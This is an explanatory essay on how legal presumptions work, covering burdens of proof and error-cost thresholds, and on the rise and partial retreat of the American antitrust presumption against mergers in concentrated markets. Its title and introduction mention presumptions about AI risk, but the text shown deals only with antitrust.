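# How policy presumptions about AI risk form, shift and partly revert

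## What is a policy presumption, and what justifies one?

A policy presumption is what regulators assume about a harm until someone proves otherwise. For example, Heinz tried to merge with a rival maker of baby food, which would have left two sellers in the market instead of three. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the courts had to decide before anyone could see how the merger would affect prices. The federal appeals court in Washington presumed that such a merger lessens competition, and in 2001 it ruled against the companies because they had not rebutted that presumption.

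Legislators and agencies often regulate risk on the basis of an uncertain forecast, and their starting assumption settles the many cases in which neither side can prove much. American antitrust law offers a well-documented example. The Supreme Court adopted a presumption against mergers in concentrated markets in *Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), economists and later courts weakened it, and part of it has since come back. Governments now have to choose starting assumptions about advanced AI, and the European Union chose one when it included in its AI Act a presumption about models trained with more than a set amount of computation.

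### The parts of a presumption

*An Enquiry Meet for the Case* (Salop, 2017) defines a legal presumption as an inference that if Fact A is shown, Fact B is true, or at least likely enough to count as initially proven. *What Structural Presumption?* (Sullivan, 2016) calls these the basic fact and the presumed fact and gives an old common-law example. Once a court accepts that a person disappeared and nobody has heard from them for seven years, it must find that the person has died, unless somebody gives another explanation for the absence.

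In merger cases the basic fact is largely a number. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all firms in a market. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page works it out for four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent:

HHI = 30² + 30² + 20² + 20² = 2,600

The index reaches its maximum of 10,000 when one firm holds the whole market, and is near zero when there are many very small firms. If the two smaller firms in the example merged, the index would rise by 800 points to 3,400. Under their 2023 guidelines, the American agencies presume that a merger is likely to enhance market power if it adds more than 100 points in a market above 1,800, so the presumption would apply here. The presumed fact, harm to competition, then needs no separate proof at the outset.

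People often use "presumption" to mean a finding, a consensus or an inference, all of which work differently. A finding is what a decision-maker concludes about one case after hearing the evidence. A consensus is a belief that experts share. It may be the reason for a presumption, but a court or agency can ignore it until some rule or practice gives it force. Inferences are the hardest to keep separate from presumptions. In *Problems with Presumptions*, Rice and Cutter (2002) complain that courts use "presumption" as a synonym for the logical inference on which a presumption rests. An inference is only as strong as the evidence for it, and a judge may decline to draw it. A formal presumption obliges the judge to accept the presumed fact if nobody contests it, even when the basic fact that triggers the presumption is weak evidence.

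Sullivan thinks this confusion has damaged merger law. He reads the antitrust presumption as a plain economic inference, and he argues that courts that treat concentration as a way to shift burdens will tend to undervalue it once the merging firms have replied. Salop thinks a presumption can both express a prediction based on market facts and shift a burden. His looser usage suits the study of policy better, because agencies act every day on assumptions that appear in no rule of evidence. Ritter, in *Presumptions in EU Competition Law*, considers a definition broad enough to include shortcuts and predispositions, but any attitude might then qualify. A reasonable test is whether the assumption changes who has to prove what.

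### Who must prove what

"Burden of proof" can refer to either of two duties, and Rice and Cutter observe that courts often leave unclear which one they mean. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence to put a point in dispute. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and the party that bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

A conclusive presumption bars evidence against the presumed fact. American courts apply one to naked price fixing, so defendants may deny that they fixed prices but may not argue that the prices were reasonable. A rebuttable presumption can be defeated by evidence. The disfavored party can undermine it by disputing the basic fact, or offset it by showing that the harm will not follow in this case. Hovenkamp and Shapiro write that merging firms usually argue that the agency has defined the market badly or that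 market shares exaggerate the danger, that new firms will enter and keep prices down, or that savings from the merger will cancel the harm. According to Salop, a presumption should carry no further weight once its factual basis no longer holds, but should keep some weight when it meets offsetting evidence.

Jurisdictions disagree about how much weight a presumption keeps once contrary evidence comes in. In federal civil cases, Rule 301 in the U.S. Code, *Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, requires the disfavored party to produce evidence but leaves the burden of persuasion where it was. *Rule 301* of the Idaho Rules of Evidence adds that if that party produces none, the court must deem the presumed fact proved. Many lawyers read the federal rule as a "bursting bubble", in which any adequate contrary evidence eliminates the presumption. Under *Rule 301* of the Indiana Rules of Evidence,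 the presumption keeps some effect even then. A rival school of evidence scholars would go further and shift the burden of persuasion, so that the disfavored party loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Two governments that presume harm can therefore decide the same case differently.

Having no explicit presumption still favors one side. In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff must show that harm is more likely than not, so the defendant wins if the evidence is evenly balanced. Salop calls this antitrust's implicit default, a slight presumption that the conduct is benign.

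### The decision rule

The usual justification for presuming anything treats regulation as a choice between two errors. A false negative allows something harmful, at a cost *H*. A false positive restricts something harmless, at a cost *B*, the benefit that society forgoes. Let *p* be the probability that the activity is harmful. Allowing it has an expected cost of *pH*, and restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*. Restriction is the cheaper course when

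*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*

Adding *pB* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *H*) > *B*, and so

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false negative is four times as bad as a false positive (*H* = 4*B*), the threshold falls to 0.2, and the regulator should restrict some activities that are probably harmless. If a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative (*B* = 4*H*), it rises to 0.8, and the regulator should allow some activities that are probably harmful. In Salop's dollar example, some conduct gains consumers $10 million if it is benign, loses them $20 million if it is harmful, and has a 40 percent chance of being harmful. Allowing it loses consumers $2 million on average, even though it is probably benign.

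Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012) makes the same point with an analogy from medicine. A doctor deciding whether to treat a disease would ask how likely the disease is, what the treatment does for the sick, and what it does to the healthy. The doctor would not set the threshold by declaring it better for ten healthy people to suffer side effects than for one sick person to go without treatment. By the same reasoning, neither "better safe than sorry" nor a general wish to protect innovation is by itself an argument for a presumption. Some legal theorists still defend this approach. Günther's *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (2026), for example, derives both a judge's threshold for guilt and the judge's starting belief from minimizing the expected costs of injustice.

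The same arithmetic applies to rebuttal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes the standard method, which multiplies the prior odds of a hypothesis by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, shows that various legal decision rules amount to testing whether such a ratio passes a threshold.

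Suppose a regulator puts the probability of harm at 0.7, or odds of 7 to 3. A company then produces evidence that is three times likelier to turn up if the activity is harmless. The odds fall to 7 to 9, and the probability to 7/16, or about 0.44. If the two possible errors are equally bad, that is below the threshold, and the company has defeated the presumption. With *H* = 4*B* the threshold is 0.2, so the restriction stands, and the company would need evidence more than nine times likelier if the activity is harmless. With *B* = 4*H* the threshold is 0.8, so the initial 0.7 never justified a presumption of harm. Regulators who agree on the facts and how to interpret them can therefore still disagree about whether to restrict the activity, because they differ on how bad each error would be.

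They may also start from different priors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proposal by the statisticians Meester and Sjerps that experts accompany any likelihood ratio with a table of what it does to a range of priors. For the company's three-to-one evidence the table looks like this:

| Probability of harm before | After the evidence | Presumption of harm if *H* = 4*B* (threshold 0.2) | If *H* = *B* (0.5) | If *B* = 4*H* (0.8) |
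|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.13 | falls | never arose | never arose |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | stands | falls | never arose |
| 0.8 | 0.57 | stands | stands | never arose |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | stands | stands | falls |

The row for 0.8 matches an example in Salop's *The Evolution and Vitality of Merger Presumptions* (2015). He imagines 100 mergers of a type that is harmful 80 percent of the time, and trials whose evidence points the wrong way in a quarter of cases. After the trials, 35 mergers would look beneficial, but only 15 of them would be. A court that believed the evidence would be wrong about 57 percent of those 35. If the error rate fell to 10 percent, 26 mergers would look beneficial and 18 of them would be. At an error rate of 20 percent, exactly half of the mergers that looked beneficial would be. So if wrongly allowing a merger is as bad as wrongly blocking one, evidence of harmlessness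 should win only if it is more reliable than the presumption it contradicts.

The analysis so far covers a single decision, but a legal rule also changes what people do afterwards. Salop's extreme example is capital punishment for overtime parking. Nobody would overstay and the courts would make no mistakes, but the rule would still be terrible. He concedes that such deterrence effects are hard to measure, and suggests treating the two errors as equally harmful unless there is a specific reason not to. Much of the argument about presumptions is over what counts as a specific reason. When Judge Frank Easterbrook claimed in 1984 that markets correct wrongly tolerated monopolies faster than courts correct wrong prohibitions, he was in effect arguing that *H* is small relative to *B*. Nobody can measure *p*, *H* or *B* directly, and Salop offers the formulas to sharpen intuition, without expecting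 judges to calculate.

### What makes a presumption strong

According to Salop, a court should base its initial belief about a category of conduct on economic theory, empirical evidence and judicial experience. For mergers, theory explains how a merger can raise prices, since a few firms can settle on a high price more easily than many can. Studies test this explanation by comparing prices in more and less concentrated markets, and past cases show how often the prediction held.

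These sources determine both the court's best guess and how confident it should be in that guess. Salop supposes conduct with expected harms of $150, very likely between $100 and $200, and expected benefits of $100, very likely between $80 and $120. The ranges barely overlap, so a trial would seldom reveal that benefits exceed harms, and a conclusive presumption would lose little. A trial would be more useful if both ranges were much wider around the same averages. A court may also do better to rely on the presumption alone when the available evidence is expensive or likely to mislead, which is how Salop explains the flat ban on price fixing.

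Some presumptions have little to do with probability. Salop cites a negligence case in which any one of five doctors might have been at fault, so the probability for each was only 20 percent. The court presumed negligence anyway, because the doctors had the information and the patient did not. This kind of presumption is a way to get evidence from those who have it, and it can be sensible even when *p* is low.

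Critics of newer presumptions object that too little experience supports them. A 2024 submission to the OECD argues that a presumption is proportionate only where outcomes are highly predictable, and that predictability comes mainly from long legal, economic and practical experience. Wolters Kluwer's *Presume at Your Peril* makes a similar complaint about recent competition proposals and warns that they will discourage investment. The critics have a good case against strong presumptions that lack a record. But an agency with no record must still allow the activity or restrict it, and either choice relies on assumptions about *p*, *H* and *B*. Inexperience seems to justify making a presumption easy to rebut, but it does not by itself show whether the presumption should favor allowing the activity or restricting it.

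A presumption can also prevent people from getting the experience that would correct it. Salop compares this to a gambler with two slot machines who has a bad run on the better one, rationally stops playing it, and never learns that it was better. A ban has the same effect, since conduct that nobody engages in generates no data. Permitting the conduct generates data, but the results may include the harm itself.

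### Where a presumption is held

Salop distinguishes between the economic presumption, the agencies' enforcement presumption and the legal presumption that courts apply. These can change at different times, so a claim that "the presumption" has weakened or returned is ambiguous unless the reader knows which one is meant.

Among experts, the burden of proof is informal and falls on whoever disagrees with the field. A presumption of harm has formed when most specialists expect harm by default and ask dissenters for evidence. It has weakened when they want case-specific evidence before expecting harm, and it has partly returned when new theory or data leads them to expect harm again under stated conditions. Sullivan's summary of merger economics includes examples of the first and last of these stages. In 1955 the economist George Stigler thought that sound economics supported prohibiting most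 mergers involving a firm with more than a fifth of the market. When Sullivan wrote, the mainstream view was that large increases in concentration have at least a modest causal link to harm in many circumstances.

Agency practice is easier to observe. A presumption forms when an agency publishes a threshold or regularly acts against the cases that cross one. It weakens when the agency raises the threshold or lets such cases through, and it partly returns when the agency lowers the threshold or acts against more of those cases, without fully restoring its earlier position. Published thresholds alone are an unreliable guide. The 1992 merger guidelines set the presumption at an HHI increase of 100 points in highly concentrated markets. Salop reports a study by Malcolm Coate of FTC staff memoranda from 1993 to 2010, covering mergers that had already raised concerns among the staff. The agency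 challenged only 47 percent of those that added fewer than 800 points, compared with 86 percent of those that added more than 1,000.

In binding law, a presumption forms when a statute or a controlling court decision shifts a burden. It can weaken without being repealed if judges accept thinner rebuttals or legislators carve out exemptions. It partly returns when rebuttal becomes harder again, or when the old burden is restored for a narrower class of cases. The law can change before the other two levels do. Italy's 2022 competition statute presumes that companies that rely on digital platforms to reach their customers are economically dependent on them, and requires the platform to disprove it. Critics object that this presumption was adopted without a prior body of experience. The law can also lag behind the other levels. The Supreme Court largely stopped deciding merger cases after the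 early 1970s, and as Sullivan points out, its decisions from that period still bind the lower courts, although few economists now share the confidence in market structure that prevailed when the Court wrote them.

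## How did American antitrust come to presume that concentrated markets do harm?

The presumption the Supreme Court adopted in 1963 grew out of research economists began at Harvard in the 1930s. Economic theory had dealt mainly with perfect competition, in which no seller can influence the price, and monopoly, in which one seller sets it. In 1933, Edward Chamberlin and Joan Robinson each published a book that opened up the study of markets in between. *The Rise, Fall, and Legacy of the Structure-Conduct-Performance Paradigm* (Panhans 2024) describes how Chamberlin's Harvard colleague Edward Mason turned this theory into a program for studying real industries.

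In this approach, structure means features of a market such as how many sellers it has, how large they are, and how hard it is for a new firm to enter. Conduct is what the sellers do, including whether they compete on price or collude. Performance is the result in prices, profits and output. The approach holds that structure shapes conduct, which in turn shapes performance. If this is right, regulators can predict harm by measuring market shares, without catching anyone colluding.

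### What Bain measured

Joe Bain, who studied under Mason and then taught at Berkeley, supplied the best-known evidence. His *Relation of Profit Rate to Industry Concentration* (1951) compared profit rates across American manufacturing industries from 1936 to 1940. He measured concentration by the eight largest firms' combined share of the market.

Profits jumped at a threshold of concentration. Profit rates averaged 11.8 percent in industries where the eight largest firms held more than 70 percent of the market, compared with 7.5 percent in less concentrated industries. Within each group, Panhans reports, profits did not rise with concentration. Bain inferred that there were two kinds of oligopoly, one concentrated enough for firms to price like monopolists and one in which prices stayed close to the competitive level.

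High profits normally attract new firms, so Bain also had to explain why the profits lasted. In *Barriers to New Competition* (1956) he studied what keeps entrants out, such as the capital they need or the scale they must reach to produce cheaply. Industries with very high entry barriers had distinctly higher average profits, and he thought this effect was separate from the effect of concentration. The most profitable industries also tended to sell strongly differentiated products, such as cars, liquor, cigarettes and good fountain pens.

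The research was weakest on conduct, which Bain acknowledged was hard to observe in data. His statistical work related structure directly to performance, and he relied on case studies of light bulbs, oil, cigarettes and steel to study conduct. These suggested that sellers in very concentrated industries often took account of each other's behavior without colluding.

Bain did not regard large firms as harmful in themselves. He thought policymakers should normally accept rising concentration when it made production more efficient. In his 1959 textbook he discussed grocery chains at length. They could sell at 10 to 15 percent below independent shops' prices and still make a profit, and he judged their spread "in the net a favorable change". He also wanted Congress to repeal the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936, which stopped large buyers from obtaining discriminatory discounts, because he thought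 it weakened price competition. He advised keeping markets no more than moderately concentrated, a much milder policy than the courts later adopted.

### A statute without a test

Congress had rewritten merger law before most of this research appeared. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and the Celler-Kefauver amendment of 1950 made clear that it covers purchases of a company's assets as well as stock. Carstensen (2015), in *The Philadelphia National Bank Presumption*, reads the word "may" as a decision by Congress to accept some false positives to avoid allowing harmful mergers. But the statute did not specify how likely the harm had to be, or how judges should estimate it.

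In *Brown Shoe* (1962), the Supreme Court reasoned that if it approved a merger that gave one shoe company 5 percent of a market, it might have to approve similar mergers by its competitors, and the market would gradually become the oligopoly that Congress wanted to prevent. This argument applies even if the merger itself hurts no one. It also left lower courts without a usable rule. Richard Posner, who began clerking at the Court that year, later called the opinion "very murky and meandering".

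### How the research reached the Court

Meanwhile, lawyers had begun to read the economists. In *Horizontal Mergers, Market Structure, and Burdens of Proof*, Hovenkamp and Shapiro trace the influence of Bain and his successors to a 1960 *Harvard Law Review* article by Derek Bok, who taught law at Harvard. Bok wrote that lawyers had learned to see the number and relative size of firms as among the most important determinants of competition, and he argued for a simplified approach to merger cases.

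Posner was then a junior editor of the review and checked the citations in part of Bok's article. He remembered the article when *Philadelphia National Bank* reached the Court, where he was clerking for Justice William Brennan. In *Interview with Richard Posner*, an oral history by Durr (2011), he said that he took the idea of a simple prima facie case from Bok, and that he "didn't know any economics" at the time. Brennan's clerks wrote the opinions, and Posner did not recall much editing.

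This account depends on Posner's memory of events almost fifty years earlier, and in the same interview he misdates the 1950 amendment to 1952. He repeated the story in a second interview for a symposium on the case. Robertson (2015), in *Editor's Note*, thinks the second interview settled decades of speculation about who wrote the opinion. Salop is slightly more cautious, saying that Posner "apparently" drafted it.

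The published opinion cites Bok's article, which supports the link to him. The Court also wrote in the opinion that competition is likely to be greatest when there are many sellers and none has a significant share, and called this "common ground among most economists". It took the sentence about many sellers from a 1959 comment in the *Yale Law Journal*. The economics therefore went through two law reviews and a clerk with no training in economics before becoming law. The claim of consensus was still fair. Even George Stigler, later a leading figure of the Chicago School, predicted that collusion would work better in more concentrated markets.

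### The test in *Philadelphia National Bank*

The boards of the Philadelphia National Bank and the Girard Trust Corn Exchange Bank agreed to merge in November 1960. The trial court approved the merger in January 1962, and the Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 1963. Salop gives the market shares:

| Bank | Share of loans | Share of deposits |
|---|---|---|
| First Pennsylvania | 23.8% | 22.1% |
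| Philadelphia National | 19.8% | 21.3% |
| Girard | 14.6% | 14.5% |
| Fourth largest | 10.2% | 9.9% |
| Fifth largest | 9.0% | 9.3% |
| All others | 22.6% | 22.9% |

The merged bank would have been the largest in the market, with a little over a third of it. The Court did not use the HHI, but it is easy to calculate what the merger would have done to it. When firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by

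(*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*

For loans, the merger would have raised the index by 2 × 19.8 × 14.6, or about 578 points. Salop estimates that the index would have ended slightly above 2,000, so the merger would trigger the presumption in the 2023 guidelines too.

Under the Court's test, a court must block a merger that both gives one firm an "undue percentage share" of the market and significantly increases concentration, unless there is evidence "clearly showing" that the merger is unlikely to harm competition. The Court did not say what share is undue in general.

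The Court justified the test largely on practical grounds. It said that merger cases require a forecast and the economic data are complex and elusive, so judges should simplify the question where they can without defeating the statute's purpose. It had reasoned similarly in 1958, explaining that conclusive presumptions against practices such as price fixing avoid long and often fruitless investigations. Mergers can make production cheaper, however, so the presumption against them was rebuttable.

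Rebuttal was still very hard. The merging banks argued that the remaining banks would compete vigorously, that the merger would bring efficiencies, and that a bigger bank would help Philadelphia's economy. The Court rejected all three. Benefits outside the relevant market did not count, and benefits inside it counted only if the banks could not get them without merging, for example by opening new offices. Salop notes that the words "clearly showing" seem to shift both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion to the merging firms. If so, the firms would probably lose even in some cases where the evidence slightly favored them.

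Carstensen finds it striking how little the Court wrote about the basis or strength of this influential presumption. He reports that more than 30 of the majority's 49 pages deal with whether section 7 applied to bank mergers at all.

### How the presumption hardened

The Supreme Court's caseload and membership helped the presumption spread. Until 1974, the losing side in a Justice Department antitrust case could appeal directly from the trial court to the Supreme Court, so the Court had to decide many merger cases itself. In 1962 Arthur Goldberg replaced Felix Frankfurter, and Posner remembered this as giving the Court a solid majority of five liberals.

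In *Von's Grocery* (1966), that majority ruled against Von's purchase of a competing Los Angeles chain, Shopping Bag Food Stores, even though the two together had only 7.5 percent of the market. The trial court had found no reasonable probability that the merger would substantially lessen competition, according to the syllabus of the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Von's Grocery Co* (1966). The Supreme Court pointed instead to a trend toward fewer and larger grocers. The number of single-store grocery owners in the area had fallen from 5,365 in 1950 to 3,818 in 1961, according to Lexplug's case summary, *United States v. Von's Grocery Co*.

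By the formula above, a merger of two firms with a combined share of 7.5 percent raises the HHI by at most 2 × 3.75², or about 28 points, which happens when the firms are equal in size. That is less than a twentieth of the increase in Philadelphia. Justice Potter Stewart complained in dissent that the only consistency he could find in section 7 cases was that "the Government always wins". The presumption was still formally rebuttable, but it would be conclusive in practice if merging firms always lost.

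Posner argued *Von's* for the government, and he also argued *Schwinn* (1967). Schwinn, a bicycle manufacturer, limited the territories in which its distributors could resell its bicycles. The Court held that once a manufacturer has sold its goods, restrictions on where or to whom the buyer may resell them are illegal per se. This presumption was conclusive, so it applied regardless of the manufacturer's size or reasons. The ruling had little to do with Bain's research, which compared markets with few and many sellers. But like the merger decisions, it reflected the belief that judges could condemn whole categories of business conduct without examining the effects in each case.

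The Justice Department published its first merger guidelines in 1968, under Donald Turner, who headed its Antitrust Division and had a doctorate in economics from Harvard. Turner's name is also on the government's brief in *Von's*. The guidelines made market structure the focus of the department's analysis. In the most concentrated markets, the department would ordinarily challenge a merger between two firms that each had little more than 4 percent of the market. The guidelines also followed *Brown Shoe* in applying stricter scrutiny where concentration was rising. The economist Ewald Grether, quoted by Panhans, wrote in 1970 that the structure-conduct-performance literature had influenced the guidelines and that the Supreme Court was drawing heavily on that literature. By then most specialists, the enforcement agencies and the courts presumed that concentration does harm.

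### How strong was the evidence?

Bain's profit figures came from years when the American economy was recovering from the Depression and went through another sharp recession in 1937 and 1938. Gort and Singamsetti, in *Concentration and Profit Rates*, suggest that his result may largely reflect differences in how industries respond to the business cycle. But they add that his data may have understated the relationship between concentration and profits, because he had to assign each firm wholly to its main industry.

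More basically, Bain compared industries and did not observe what happened when firms merged. Concentrated industries might be profitable because their largest firms are efficient, as Harold Demsetz later argued. The evidence on entry barriers was also uncertain. *Entry and Long-Term Trends in Industry Performance* reports that a study by Mann of concentrated industries from 1950 to 1966 found significantly higher returns only where the barriers were "very high", not where they were "substantial".

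The Court's rule also did not follow from Bain's numbers. Philadelphia's five largest banks already had about 77 percent of the market before the merger, which put it above Bain's threshold of 70 percent for the eight largest firms. Bain had found no connection between concentration and profits above that threshold, so his results, taken literally, gave no reason to expect that this merger would make things worse. Economists later disagreed about whether profits jump at a threshold or rise continuously with concentration, as *The Concentration-Profitability Relationship* explains. If they rise continuously, the case against the banks is much stronger.

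Some evidence suggested that blocking mergers would sacrifice little efficiency. Studies of economies of scale commonly found that unit costs stayed about the same over a wide range of firm sizes. Peltzman (1977) cites work by Bain and Stigler, both of whom put the smallest efficient steel company at about 2 percent of national output. If companies that small can produce as cheaply as large ones, even moderate evidence of harm can justify a presumption. But the gains from size varied by industry, and Bain's work on grocery chains suggested that they were large in retailing.

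All this seems enough to justify a rebuttable presumption in a market like Philadelphia's, but not nearly enough to justify *Von's*. The politics behind the 1950 amendment matter more for that decision. Senator Estes Kefauver, one of the amendment's sponsors, warned the Senate that people who lose the power to direct their economic welfare also lose the means to direct their political future. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority in *Von's* that Congress had wanted to keep a large number of small competitors in business. For someone with that goal, the loss of 1,500 independent grocers was a harm in itself, even though the chains charged less.

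It is hard to tell how much this fear influenced *Philadelphia National Bank*. In the oral history, Posner discusses Bok's article and the appeal of a simple rule but does not mention political power. Hovenkamp and Shapiro's defense of the structural presumption assumes that merger law exists to protect consumers and other trading partners. They concede that if its goal were to limit corporate political power or protect small firms, the presumption would look different or might not apply at all. In the 1960s the courts did not have to choose between these goals, because either one was a reason to rule against the merging companies. But the Court had cited economists' agreement as a reason for its rule, which left the rule vulnerable if economists changed their minds.

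## What weakened the antitrust presumption after 1973?

The agreement among economists that the Supreme Court had cited began to weaken in the early 1970s. In 1973 Harold Demsetz, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), proposed a different explanation for the high profits that Bain had found in concentrated industries. According to Essential Scholars (2023), he got the idea from a remark at a University of Chicago club that General Motors was the only profitable carmaker. If concentration let carmakers keep prices high, the smaller ones should have been profitable too. Demsetz suspected that General Motors was profitable because it performed better, which would also explain why it was so large.

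### Why efficient firms can look like colluding ones

Demsetz (1973), in *Industry Structure, Market Rivalry, and Public Policy*, argues that in a market new firms can enter freely, concentration and profit rise together even if nobody colludes. A few firms can win most of such a market only if they make or sell the product better than others, or if a few large firms can make it more cheaply than many small ones. A firm with such an advantage expands, which makes the market more concentrated, and earns more than its rivals, which raises the industry's average profit.

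Suppose three industries each sell 1,000 units. In the first, which is fragmented, ten equal firms make the product for $9 a unit and sell it for $10. In the second, one firm has learned to make it for $6.50 and has grown to 60 percent of the market. Four others, with 10 percent each, still spend $9 a unit, and the price stays at $10 because buyers still need their output. The third industry has the same market shares as the second, but all five firms spend $9 a unit and collude to charge $12.

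| Industry | HHI | Price | Leader's profit on sales | Small firms' profit on sales | Average profit on sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmented | 1,000 | $10 | no leader | 10% | 10% |
| Efficient leader | 4,000 | $10 | 35% | 10% | 25% |
| Colluding | 4,000 | $12 | 25% | 25% | 25% |

An economist who saw only the HHI and the average profit could not tell the efficient leader from the colluders, but small firms' profits distinguish them. Collusion raises the price for everyone who sells the product, so if collusion explained the high profits, small firms should earn more in concentrated industries than elsewhere. Demsetz found that large firms did, but small firms did not.

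Two possibilities weaken this test. Small firms may have higher costs in concentrated industries, because scale often matters there, and the extra costs could cancel out their gains from a collusive price. If the small colluders in the example spent $10.80 per unit, they would earn 10 percent on sales, the same as the small firms competing with an efficient leader. A leading firm might also have market power that its smaller rivals lack, for instance because of a famous brand.

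Still, the argument seriously weakened the inference from Bain's data. If high average profits are about as likely under efficiency as under collusion, observing them should barely change a regulator's estimate of the probability of harm. But this only removes evidence of harm; it doesn't show that concentration is safe. Demsetz's argument also concerns firms that grow by winning customers, whereas a merger raises concentration the day it closes, whether or not either firm is efficient. A lawyer could therefore accept everything Demsetz said about General Motors and still presume harm if General Motors tried to buy Ford.

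In 1977, Peltzman argued that when an industry concentrates because some firms have adopted a cheaper technology, the price will fall or at least not rise. It may not fall far enough to eliminate the extra profits, either because the technology spreads slowly or because the new concentration permits collusion. Even so, he thought attempts to stop the process would "merely waste resources without benefiting consumers". In the example, a regulator who held the efficient leader to 100 units would force other firms to make the remaining 500 at an extra cost of $1,250, and buyers would still pay $10.

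Peltzman also noticed an implication that does not match the pattern Bain reported. Some inventions favor small firms, and if such an invention spreads slowly, those firms should earn unusually high profits while their industry becomes less concentrated. High profits should then appear at low concentration as well as high.

### What counts as harm, and how long it lasts

Robert Bork, a Yale law professor who had studied at Chicago, also attacked the presumption. In *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978) he argued that courts should enforce antitrust law only to protect consumer welfare, and that they had often protected small firms from more efficient rivals at consumers' expense. The book did much to establish the consumer welfare standard, the view that conduct should be judged by its effect on buyers and other trading partners, mainly through price, output and quality. (Bork himself also counted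 gains to producers.) Under this standard, the loss of independent grocers that alarmed the majority in *Von's* counts as a harm only if shoppers pay more or get less.

Bork suggested treating mergers between competitors as presumptively lawful up to a market share of about 40 percent. The merger of the Philadelphia banks, which together had a little over a third of their market, would have been presumed lawful under that rule.

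Frank Easterbrook, then a law professor at Chicago, argued in *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984) that competition tends to correct even real harms. If a court wrongly tolerates a monopoly, the monopoly's high prices attract new firms, whose competition eventually ends it. But when a court wrongly prohibits a useful practice, competitors cannot undo the mistake, and the precedent binds other firms until a later court overrules it.

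The effect on the decision rule depends on how long each mistake lasts. Suppose a wrongly tolerated practice costs *h* a year for *m* years, until entry ends the harm, and a wrong prohibition costs *b* a year for *c* years, until a court corrects it. Then *H* = *hm* and *B* = *bc*, and restriction is justified when

*p* > *bc* / (*bc* + *hm*)

If the yearly costs are equal, the threshold becomes *c* / (*c* + *m*). If a wrong precedent lasts 20 years and a monopoly lasts 5, the threshold is 0.8. If the monopoly also lasts 20 years, the threshold returns to 0.5 and Easterbrook's argument gives no reason to raise it.

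These durations depend on the market and the doctrine, and they vary a lot. The Court overruled *Schwinn* after ten years, but its flat ban on minimum resale prices lasted from 1911 to 2007. A bigger problem for Easterbrook's argument is that a wrong acquittal can also become a precedent. New firms may erode one monopolist's position, but meanwhile companies in other markets can adopt the practice the court has just declared lawful. His asymmetry is largest if one compares a single tolerated monopoly with a prohibition that binds everybody.

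Gavil and Salop (2020), in *Probability, Presumptions and Evidentiary Burdens in Antitrust Analysis*, argue that critics of antitrust mostly assumed this asymmetry, and that the assumption is especially poor for exclusionary conduct, such as contracts that keep customers away from a rival. Where large scale makes production cheaper, or where a product becomes more useful as more people use it, entrants may have trouble dislodging a dominant firm, so *m* is large. In their view, courts that worry too much about false positives now demand so much proof from plaintiffs that the default has moved from neutral to favoring defendants. Judges also bear the cost of ever more evidence without checking whether it makes their decisions more accurate. Gavil and Salop would require less proof from plaintiffs when the type of conduct is more likely to do harm.

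*Against The Sliding Scale*, a reply to them, argues that they blame the wrong school. Phillip Areeda of Harvard, who did not belong to the Chicago School, first set out the modern procedure for judging most business agreements in a 1981 pamphlet for federal judges. The plaintiff must show either actual harm or market power, the defendant may then show benefits, and the plaintiff may answer that a less restrictive arrangement would achieve them. Chicago scholars wanted a stricter test. In a 1984 case about televised college football, Easterbrook asked the Supreme Court to require proof of a large market share, and the Court refused. It refused again two years later in a case about dentists.

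The author also doubts that judges could adjust the burden of proof as finely as Gavil and Salop would like. If proof of harm and proof of market power are both too demanding, the only alternative courts have found is to accept proof that the agreement exists, which is hardly a burden.

But *Against The Sliding Scale* also contains figures that help Gavil and Salop. Michael Carrier found that plaintiffs failed at the first step in 84 percent of these cases from 1977 to 1999, and in 97 percent from 1999 to 2009. *Against The Sliding Scale* concedes that the Chicago School "may have de facto won the war". The figures cover only reported cases, and defendants may settle the strongest claims before a judge rules, so they do not show how many harmful agreements escaped liability. They do suggest that who designed the procedure matters less than how much proof judges demand when they apply it.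 Areeda could have designed the test while the Chicago School's fear of false positives determined how much proof plaintiffs needed to pass it.

### How the courts and agencies retreated

The Supreme Court first weakened the presumption in *General Dynamics* (1974), before Bork and Easterbrook had published these works. The government had challenged a combination of two coal producers because of their shares of past production. The Court accepted that such shares would ordinarily be enough to find the deal unlawful. But one of the companies had already promised most of its coal to existing customers under long-term contracts and had few reserves left to compete for new contracts. Its past sales therefore overstated its importance for future competition, and the government lost.

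The decision kept the presumption from *Philadelphia National Bank* (1963) but gave merging firms a way to attack the basic fact behind it. President Richard Nixon had appointed four of the five justices in the majority. The fifth, Potter Stewart, wrote the opinion and had earlier complained in *Von's* that the government always won. William Brennan, who had delivered the 1963 opinion, dissented.

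The retreat was much sharper in *GTE Sylvania* (1977). Sylvania, a television maker with a small market share, restricted the locations from which its retailers could sell, which was automatically illegal under *Schwinn*. The Court overruled *Schwinn* and told judges to weigh such restrictions case by case, because a manufacturer that limits competition among its own retailers may compete better against other brands. A shop has more reason to advertise and offer repairs if a discounter next door cannot take the resulting sales. *History and Turning the Antitrust Page* (Cheffins, 2021) notes that the Court explicitly drew on Chicago School writing. Some of it was by Richard Posner, who had argued *Schwinn* for the government ten years earlier.

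Until then, economists and judges had mainly recognized savings inside a firm, such as cheaper production. *Against The Sliding Scale* attributes the change partly to transaction-cost economics, which was an advance in theory more than in measurement. This field studies the costs of making and enforcing deals, and it helped judges see that contracts between firms can save money too.

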